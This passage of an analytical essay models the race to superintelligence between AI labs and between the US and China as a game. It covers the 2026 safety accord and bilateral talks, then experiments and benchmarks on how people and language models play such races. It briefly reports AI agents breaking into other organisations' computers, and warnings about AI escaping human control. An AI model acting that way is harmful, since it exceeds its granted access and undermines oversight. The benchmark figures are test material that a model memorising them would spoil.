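| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete for the prize but count all the danger they create | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
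| Labs ignore the danger to others but have no prize to race for | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If the labs already count all the danger they create, removing the contest lowers the chance by only 27 points, or 39% of the difference. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as though the prize were three times as large.

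### How much of this is assumed

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040: Plan A*, so they are assumptions rather than results. The number of labs and the estimate of how much safety rules would help come from the same example. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and then chooses how strongly a head start affects the prize so that this is the equilibrium. The contest is bound to look important, because this choice makes it account for whatever speed the other forces don't explain.

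The conclusion is weaker if the danger is lower. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for 44% of the difference on average. Below about 12%, the method fails because labs that ignore the danger to others would move at least that fast even without a contest. The surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though they ask about AI in general, not a takeoff at full speed.

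The common rule is also close to a complete halt, with less than a thousandth of computing power going to capability for almost six years. If a common rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, even the best one would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. If safety research didn't accumulate over time, even labs bound by a common rule would have no reason to slow down in this model.

The number of labs matters here too. Takeoff lasts almost 28 months with two labs but less than 15 months with four or five, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 81%.

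### The laboratories' game and a government's game

Gan doesn't say which two-by-two game the labs are playing, but it can be worked out from his payoff formula. The calculation below extends his model and is not a published result. Suppose each lab can choose only between the racing speed and the speed of the common rule. A lab is worth 1 without the prize, and the prize is worth 3. The last column includes a further loss of 3 if there is a catastrophe.

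| One lab's payoff | Catastrophe destroys only the lab's value | Catastrophe costs a further 3 |
|---|---|---|
| T: it alone races | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| R: all hold back | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| P: all race | 0.5 | −1.8 |
| S: it alone holds back | 0.3 | −1.5 |

In the first column, the labs are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Racing is also the better choice if one rival races and the other doesn't, so it is dominant. In the second column, holding back is dominant and the game is Harmony.

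A company can't lose more than everything it owns, so the first column fairly describes its finances. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would be closer to the second. It could have every reason to stop a race between three companies in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But it might also dread a foreign victory far more than a company dreads losing customers, which would lower S and push the government back towards racing. The people who run the companies presumably don't want to die either, so their preferences may lie between the two columns.

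One lab's restraint does little in this model. If a single lab adopts the speed of the common rule, its rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals would follow a firm that committed to caution. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the prize. With three evenly matched labs, rivals also slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's other value. With four labs, the prize must be worth more than eight times that value, and rivals speed up if it is smaller.

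Gan finds one way to slow the race without a rule. If every lab published its findings about capability at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would share in all the danger its own work created. The labs would then choose the same total effort as under the common rule. Real companies publish late and selectively, and a lab that keeps its best work private regains a head start. Publication would also help foreign labs catch up, which Gan leaves out.

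### What the companies have said and signed

Company leaders often say they would like to escape their situation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI, in its Charter, expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei favoured a joint pause. Amodei also asked for coordination in later essays, as did the employees in their petition.

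These statements suggest that the speakers prefer a shared slowdown to a shared race (R > P), but not that they prefer it to racing ahead while others slow down (R > T). A company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would also ask for a rule that bound everyone, and would break a voluntary one. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita similarly told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation not only out of public spirit but also because common limits relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. To tell whether R > T, one would need to see a company hold back when it could safely have gone ahead.

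On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. Donald Trump signed too. The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

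- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team that checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that the accord mentions no penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

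The accord doesn't limit speed, and Gan concludes that it won't slow the race because each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. It could still reduce the danger if audits led companies to do more safety work. If every lab in his model used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would also put more into capability. That is a slightly larger improvement than if one lab showed complete restraint. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance to 4.1%. But the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety research, so these figures are the best that audits might achieve.

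The signatories disagreed about what they had committed to. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more independent, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings, months before the company's models broke into other organisations' computers. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that believes both claims stands to gain a great deal and has a reason to want its rivals slowed down.

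### What a government can bind

A government can limit how fast its own companies develop AI, which the accord doesn't do. So far the US government has preferred voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to set up a process through which developers may submit their most advanced models for government review 30 days before release (Ferraro, 2026, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*).

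A national limit would reduce the pressure to hurry more than one company's restraint would, but less than an international limit. Suppose, extending the model again, that two of Gan's three labs are American, the third is Chinese, and a law makes the American labs choose one speed together. They would stop competing with each other and would take into account two thirds of the benefit of delay. With all three labs level, they would accept another month of delay if it made the industry 2.25% safer, compared with about 8.3% in an open race and 0.25% under a rule for everyone. The law would remove most of the pressure to hurry, but the American labs would still want to beat the Chinese one.

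Each government could also reduce the number of players by merging its labs into a national project. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if five teams with an enmity of 1 become two, and capabilities are public, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42%. But companies may mind losing to each other less than governments do. If five companies with an enmity of 0.5 become two national projects with an enmity of 1, the chance falls only from 45% to 42%. So turning a commercial race into a contest between states could cancel nearly all of the benefit of having fewer competitors.

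Treating the state as one player also hides a problem of trust. Before it holds back, Washington must judge whether Beijing wants to stop and whether it can make its companies stop. If it puts the first at 80% and the second at 70%, the chance of Chinese restraint is 56%. In Papenhausen's model, holding back requires 44% confidence if the probability of catastrophe is 20%, and 63% if it is 15%, so 56% is enough in the first case but not the second. Beijing has to make the same calculation about American companies. A voluntary accord gives it little reason for confidence, even if every company that signed was sincere.

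Domestic politics can leave national regulation and an international agreement each waiting for the other. American companies can argue that a speed limit at home would only let China win the race, and in a stag hunt they are right as long as China hasn't stopped. China can reply that an American promise means little while American companies can choose their own speed. Congress could get around this by passing a limit that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent one and both sides can check it. Such a law would not restrict American companies if China refused, and it would show China that the US government could bind them. Congress would still have to pass it over the objections of any company that expected to win.

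## What Washington and Beijing appear to want

A law that limited American companies only if China adopted an equivalent limit would achieve nothing if either government preferred a mutual race to mutual restraint. Outsiders can't see how the two governments rank the four outcomes, and officials within each may disagree. The best evidence is what a government does when it has to give something up, followed by binding rules, official plans, and leaders' public statements, in that order.

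### American rules, plans and remarks

The most costly American policy is restricting chip exports, because it gives up sales in one of the world's largest markets. On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the best chip that China may buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The controls are good evidence that Washington won't leave China to develop AI uncontested (P > S). But they slow China without slowing the United States, so they don't show whether Washington would accept the same limits.

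Official plans also favour racing. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This shows what some China specialists in Washington wanted, but the commission cannot start such a programme. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It proposed lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI, along with research on how to control AI systems. A government might want all of this for ordinary commercial and military reasons, without any interest in ASI.

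Trump's remarks in autumn 2026 are harder to fit to one ranking. Three of them come from the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* and Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports a social media post from around the time of the September summit. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes what he said the day after the Shenzhen meeting.

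| Date in 2026 | What Trump said | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Fears that AI will destroy humanity are a "hoax" | Racing is safe, as in Deadlock |
| About 24 September | He wants to keep AI "exactly where it is" | No new limits |
| Early November | "I don't mind guardrails", if they don't leave the United States far behind China | Some limits are acceptable |
| 19 November | "We oppose any form of robust regulation" | No strict limits |
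| 20 November | He and Xi will "do some joint guardrails" | Some shared limits are acceptable |

These remarks needn't contradict each other. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump objected to global rules at Shenzhen, but he could oppose those and still want a narrow deal with one rival. He may also accept only limits that preserve the American lead. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expressed a similar view when he told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

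The Washington Examiner reported in October 2026 that Trump had also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI as a security matter, but the US could use the task force either to race China or to reach an agreement with it.

Some members of Congress want to stop the race. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill, which hasn't become law, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. These proposals show that American preferences could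 change with an election, which gives China a reason to doubt that any American promise would last.

### What China's government and companies are aiming for

Chinese state plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for AGI or ASI. The commentator Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), similarly treats AI primarily as a tool for raising productivity.

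Zhou points out that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) all publish the weights of their leading models. This is some of the better evidence about what Beijing believes. A government that expected whoever built ASI first to dominate the world would have little reason to let its companies give their best work to the Americans. But publication also helps Chinese companies win foreign customers while their models are behind, and Beijing could forbid it later.

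Chinese companies have also ordered few H200s, according to Bessent, who thinks they are trying to build their own chips and are "probably many years behind". China seems to be accepting slower progress now in return for independence later, since a country racing as fast as it could would presumably buy every good chip available. But it may simply fear relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

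The companies are more ambitious. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was ASI. Alibaba had already planned to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. American companies are spending much more. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists plans by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totaling as much as $740 billion for 2026 alone. Companies that plan to spend this much expect to earn a great deal from AI, but most of the computing power would be useful even without ASI.

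Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs, who reports both remarks, has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in ASI. If so, a Chinese company could automate AI research to improve its products and still help start the kind of rapid self-improvement that people worried about ASI fear.

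### How far Beijing fears losing control

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance") by Qing Yuan (2026). Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

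However, the warning takes up only one sentence of a long essay, and Qing Yuan never calls for slower development. Much of the essay is about poorer countries' access to AI. It also blames repeated export controls by "certain countries" for reducing trust between the great powers and holding up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Qing Yuan would build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be a sensible way to start, but it is slow for a government that thinks ASI is close. jacquesthibs adds that some readers take the essay as the journal's own opinion, not as a change of policy.

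An earlier article on *Qiushi*'s website was more explicit about the alternative to racing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), described loss of control as a risk that more and more people considered real. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety. The article called for speeding up governance while development continued, and said the answer was "absolutely not" to refuse to develop or use AI.

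Other official work suggests that the concern is more than propaganda. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China has published a safety framework that warns of a "self-accelerating" trend in AI. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that policymakers were preparing for some of the same risks Anthropic's researchers had described. But Beijing has also dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering", and Thorbecke writes that Beijing sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

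New rules could provide better evidence of what governments want than essays do, but most are still drafts. On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported that month. The eventual law's value as evidence will depend on whether it can delay a dangerous model. China has also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. The proposal shows that Beijing considers AI strategically valuable. Like American export controls, it would restrict foreign access to technology without limiting how fast the country's own companies can develop it.

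### The rankings that fit the evidence

Restraint can mean several things, and each government's preferences seem to depend on which one is meant. The next table lists the games that best match those preferences, judging by what each government has said and done.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to all frontier AI development | Deadlock | Deadlock |
| Ban on ASI, with other AI continuing | Deadlock or Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt or Prisoner's Dilemma |
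| Slower race that keeps the American lead | Stag hunt or Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock or Prisoner's Dilemma |

The evidence is strongest for the first row. Both governments want AI for economic growth and military power, and nothing suggests that either would give up frontier AI if the other did. Both therefore seem to rank the payoffs for a complete halt as T > P > R > S.

For a ban on ASI alone, the evidence on American preferences leans towards Deadlock, because Trump opposes strict regulation and his government wants dominance. If he came to think ASI was dangerous, the American ranking could become T > R > P > S, a Prisoner's Dilemma. China's ranking may be R > T > P > S, a stag hunt, because such a ban would leave its industrial plans largely intact and its leaders have shown little sign of wanting ASI for its own sake. But the evidence on China is weak, because a government that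 had a secret ASI programme, or wanted to start one as soon as the Americans stopped, could publish the same plans.

The third row shows why limits that appeal to Washington may not appeal to Beijing. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, countries that hold back still build ASI, only more slowly. The calculation here extends their model and is not a published result. It assumes the United States has a capability lead of 0.2, the cost of catastrophe (C) is 1, and a world without ASI is worth 0.5 to each country.

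| | United States, ahead | China, behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Both keep to a ban | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.60 | −0.05 |

With these numbers, the United States would prefer a slower race to a full one, and a full race to a ban. This would be consistent with both Trump's dislike of strict regulation and his openness to guardrails that preserve the American lead. China would much prefer a ban to a slower race. A slower race would still be slightly better for it than a full one, but it would have a strong reason to cheat, because racing while the United States slowed down would raise its payoff from 0.12 to about 0.26. If Beijing thought the danger was smaller than the figure used here, a slower race could be worse for it than a full one, which is how it seems to regard many Western proposals.

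None of the evidence points clearly to Chicken. Neither government has suggested that it would let the other build ASI alone to avoid a more dangerous race, although a government with those preferences would have good reason to hide them.

### What the two governments have discussed

Trump and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) later confirmed. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the talks, the first of their kind under Trump's administration, were expected to cover the dangers of frontier models and tensions over competition. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues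 on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

At the September summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

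In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

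The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This sounds broader than the 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained.

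No public account of these meetings mentions a limit on training, computing power or the speed of development. A government with Deadlock preferences could still want everything on the agenda, because both countries benefit from preventing an escaped AI agent from starting a war, whether or not they keep racing. The talks are therefore better evidence that both governments fear accidents than that either wants to stop racing. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

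### Why cautious and defiant words prove little

China is behind, so it gains if the United States slows down. Beijing therefore has a reason to sound cautious whether it wants both countries to stop or hopes to catch up while the Americans wait. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing has stag hunt preferences, meaning that it would most like both countries to stop. If a government with those preferences would call for human control of AI 90% of the time, and a government determined to race would do so 80% of the time, such a call should raise Washington's estimate only to 53%.

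Defiant statements are also unreliable evidence of what a government wants, because in Chicken a player can call the danger a hoax to make a rival yield. Trump may be talking to voters and investors more than to Beijing. The White House Accord required no more sacrifice than these remarks, since it imposed no legal limit on any company.

Statements are better evidence of what a government wants when they don't serve the speaker's obvious interest. *Qiushi* is written in Chinese for Party officials, so its warning about human survival is less likely to be a trick to slow the Americans. If a government determined to race would be half as likely to let the journal print the warning as one that wasn't, Washington's confidence that Beijing isn't determined to race should rise from 50% to 67%. Similarly, Trump's willingness to accept guardrails is more informative than his usual opposition to them.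 Actions would be better evidence still, because a government that delayed its best model or let the other country watch how it used its chips would be giving something up. So far, neither has done so for the other's benefit.

### How each could misread the other

Each government has an unfriendly explanation for the other's conduct. In July, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected tighter American controls anyway, and thought these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If Beijing believes this, it may see an American offer to slow down as a sign of weakness and a reason to keep going. Washington can then treat Chinese self-sufficiency, which American controls have helped to cause, as proof that Beijing was always determined to win.

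This is a version of Jervis's security dilemma, which can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. Suppose Washington is 60% sure that Beijing would stop if the United States did, and then sees China expand its AI programme. A China bent on winning would certainly expand, but so would a China that wanted restraint and feared the United States. The expansion is therefore no evidence either way, and Washington should remain 60% sure.

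Washington might assume, however, that Beijing knows the United States means no harm. It would then expect a restrained China to expand only one time in ten, and its confidence would fall to 13%. That is too low for restraint in most of the stag hunts above, so the United States would speed up. If Beijing reasoned in the same way, it would take the American response as proof of its own fears. The two countries would then race even if both had preferred to stop. (The opposite mistake is possible too. If Washington took a determined China for a frightened one and stopped first, it could end up with S.)

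Language adds to the confusion. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" after the September summit and China's State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". They meant the same talks. But a Chinese official who read that American laboratories must keep their lead in "super intelligence" could reasonably take this as a plan to build ASI first. The Chinese phrase that *Qiushi* used for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, so an American reader may find more alarm in the essay than some Chinese readers do.

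If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might think that the US government had attacked it. Washington could correct this with a quick warning through the incident channel, but only if it knew of the incident, and the delay in tracing the Hugging Face break-in suggests that it might not know in time.

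## How people and AI models play race games

A government in a stag hunt has to predict what its rival will do, and it may predict badly if it assumes that real people choose like the players in a formal model. Experiments and role-playing exercises give some evidence of how people behave when they compete to build a risky technology, and researchers have run similar tests on AI models. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) points out that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, so the way the models play may affect how governments act.

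### A race for two pounds

The most direct test with human players comes from Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Between June 2024 and July 2025 they recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. The average age was 28, and 44% were South African. Each person ran a company that was racing another company for technological supremacy. Everyone who finished got £2 and could earn up to £5 more. The rules were:

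- In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half.
- Each round also pays points. Two Safe players get 1 each and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If the choices differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player gets 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
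- The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the companies are level, they split the prize.
- The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. The loser never faces a setback, but tied players do.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

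### Which game they were playing

A single round is a Deadlock, with T, P, R and S at 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6.

The prize and the setback change this over the whole race. Two players who always choose Safe can each expect half the prize plus nine points, or 59. Two who always choose Unsafe can each expect 68 (50 + 18) if they avoid a setback. If the maximum risk is m, their expected payoff is 68(1 − m), which is less than 59 when m is above about 13%. Above that, both would do better playing Safe, and the race becomes what Fernández Domingos and Han call a social dilemma.

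The game isn't necessarily a Prisoner's Dilemma, though. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe can expect 121.6(1 − m), which is more than 59 only if m is below about 51%. The next table shows the results of these formulas at different levels of risk. The 30% column is for comparison, since no group played at that level.

| One player's expected points | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
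|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: it alone is always Unsafe | 109.4 | 85.1 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| R: both are always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| P: both are always Unsafe | 61.2 | 47.6 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| S: it alone is always Safe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

If players had to make one choice and keep to it, one group would have been in a Deadlock and the other two in Stag Hunts. In the Stag Hunt at 60%, a player should choose Safe only if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will too, while at 90% it need only be 3% sure.

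But the players could change their choice every round, which made cheating more tempting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and one player chooses Unsafe once while every other choice is Safe. That player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that always playing Safe is never an equilibrium once players can respond to each other's choices. Among the four strategies they compare, the only equilibrium at a maximum risk of 90% is tit for tat with a Safe first move. At 10% and 60%, both players choose Unsafe in every round in equilibrium.

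### What people did

From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher levels and found practically no difference. They had expected people who liked risk to choose Unsafe more often. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure payment to a bet on a large win, but this choice did not predict how they raced.

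Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model predicts people's choices poorly when it assumes that successful strategies spread quickly. In that version, players choose Unsafe 99% of the time at the lowest risk level, 98% at the middle level and 2% at the highest. People chose Unsafe less often than that at the first two levels and far more often at the highest. The model matched their choices best when strategies spread slowly and players often switched at random.

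The rival's previous choice did predict what a player would do. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have also found that players copy each other, so the pattern probably isn't peculiar to this game. It suggests that a government that speeds up should expect its rival to do the same, and that a rival may reciprocate visible restraint. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and two players in the same race share a history that may explain part of it.

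### Whether falling behind makes players reckless

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised its odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and it failed the test when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared, and those who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose it again. (Choosing Unsafe also puts a player ahead, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.)

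A laggard also had good reason to take risks, whether or not it was afraid. A player who is going to lose anyway earns more each round by choosing Unsafe and will never face a setback, whereas the leader has a prize to protect. This resembles the incentive behind Subversion, the outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model where the laggard races and the leader holds back. The experiment gives that prediction only weak support, because it found no clear difference between leaders and laggards.

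A race to ASI would also differ from the experiment in who gets hurt. In the experiment, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, and a player who loses the race never suffers one. If a country lost control of ASI, its rival would suffer too. A lagging country might then take more care, because catching up recklessly could destroy it, or less, because the leader's recklessness could destroy it anyway.

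The small stakes are another reason for caution. Someone playing for £2 can choose Unsafe out of boredom or curiosity, and probably won't calculate how the risk builds up. A government would have advisers to calculate it. The lack of difference between 60% and 90% is therefore poor evidence that governments would ignore a similar rise in the chance of catastrophe. Copying a rival seems more likely to carry over to governments, because it takes no calculation and Jervis described them doing much the same.

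### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models into this race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time.

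The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. The next table shows how often five of them and the human players chose Unsafe.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

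Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme, choosing Unsafe in almost every round when the risk was lowest and hardly ever when it was highest. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time overall, which suggests that it also mostly chose Safe at the middle level. If so, it played the better equilibrium at each risk level in the table of whole-race payoffs, racing in the Deadlock and holding back in the two stag hunts. But Claude was playing against a copy of itself, which is an unusually predictable rival. Washington and Beijing don't have that advantage, and Claude might not have it against Gemini.

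GPT-5.4-nano played like people on average, but it barely responded to its rival's moves. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe much less often than people did, but its rival's last move was the best predictor of its next one, as it was for people. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Simulations that use many copies of one model could therefore miss much of the variety that makes a human rival hard to predict.

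The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive loved risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised a model's rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. So if American officials asked a model to play a Chinese leader bent on victory, it would probably race, and the officials would learn little beyond what they had assumed.

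It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested an older and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Stronger models may do much better.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding competitors usually increases the danger. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily, but there were only ten races for each model at each combination of risk and number of players, and adding players also changed the payoffs.

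### When the game comes with a story

*GT-HarmBench* tests models on several games, whereas the race experiment varies the risk within one. GPT-5.1 wrote the benchmark's 1,535 scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks. Each describes a choice in words, like the defence minister's decision about autonomous weapons, and the model chooses once, without talking to the other player. Fifteen models played both sides of every scenario. The table shows how often six of them reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, this means that both players cooperated. In Chicken it usually means the same, but an outcome where only one player gives way sometimes counts.

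| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |

The high cooperation rate in Chicken makes sense because a clash is the worst outcome for both players. The rates in the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma are harder to explain. Cooperation can be a best reply in a stag hunt but never in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, yet the average rates differ by only ten points, and five of the fifteen models cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the stag hunt.

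The models can usually find the dominant strategy. When they saw the same Prisoner's Dilemmas as payoffs without a story, they chose the equilibrium 91% of the time on average. Adding the payoffs to the stories had a smaller effect in the same direction, making the best joint outcome about eleven percentage points less common across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

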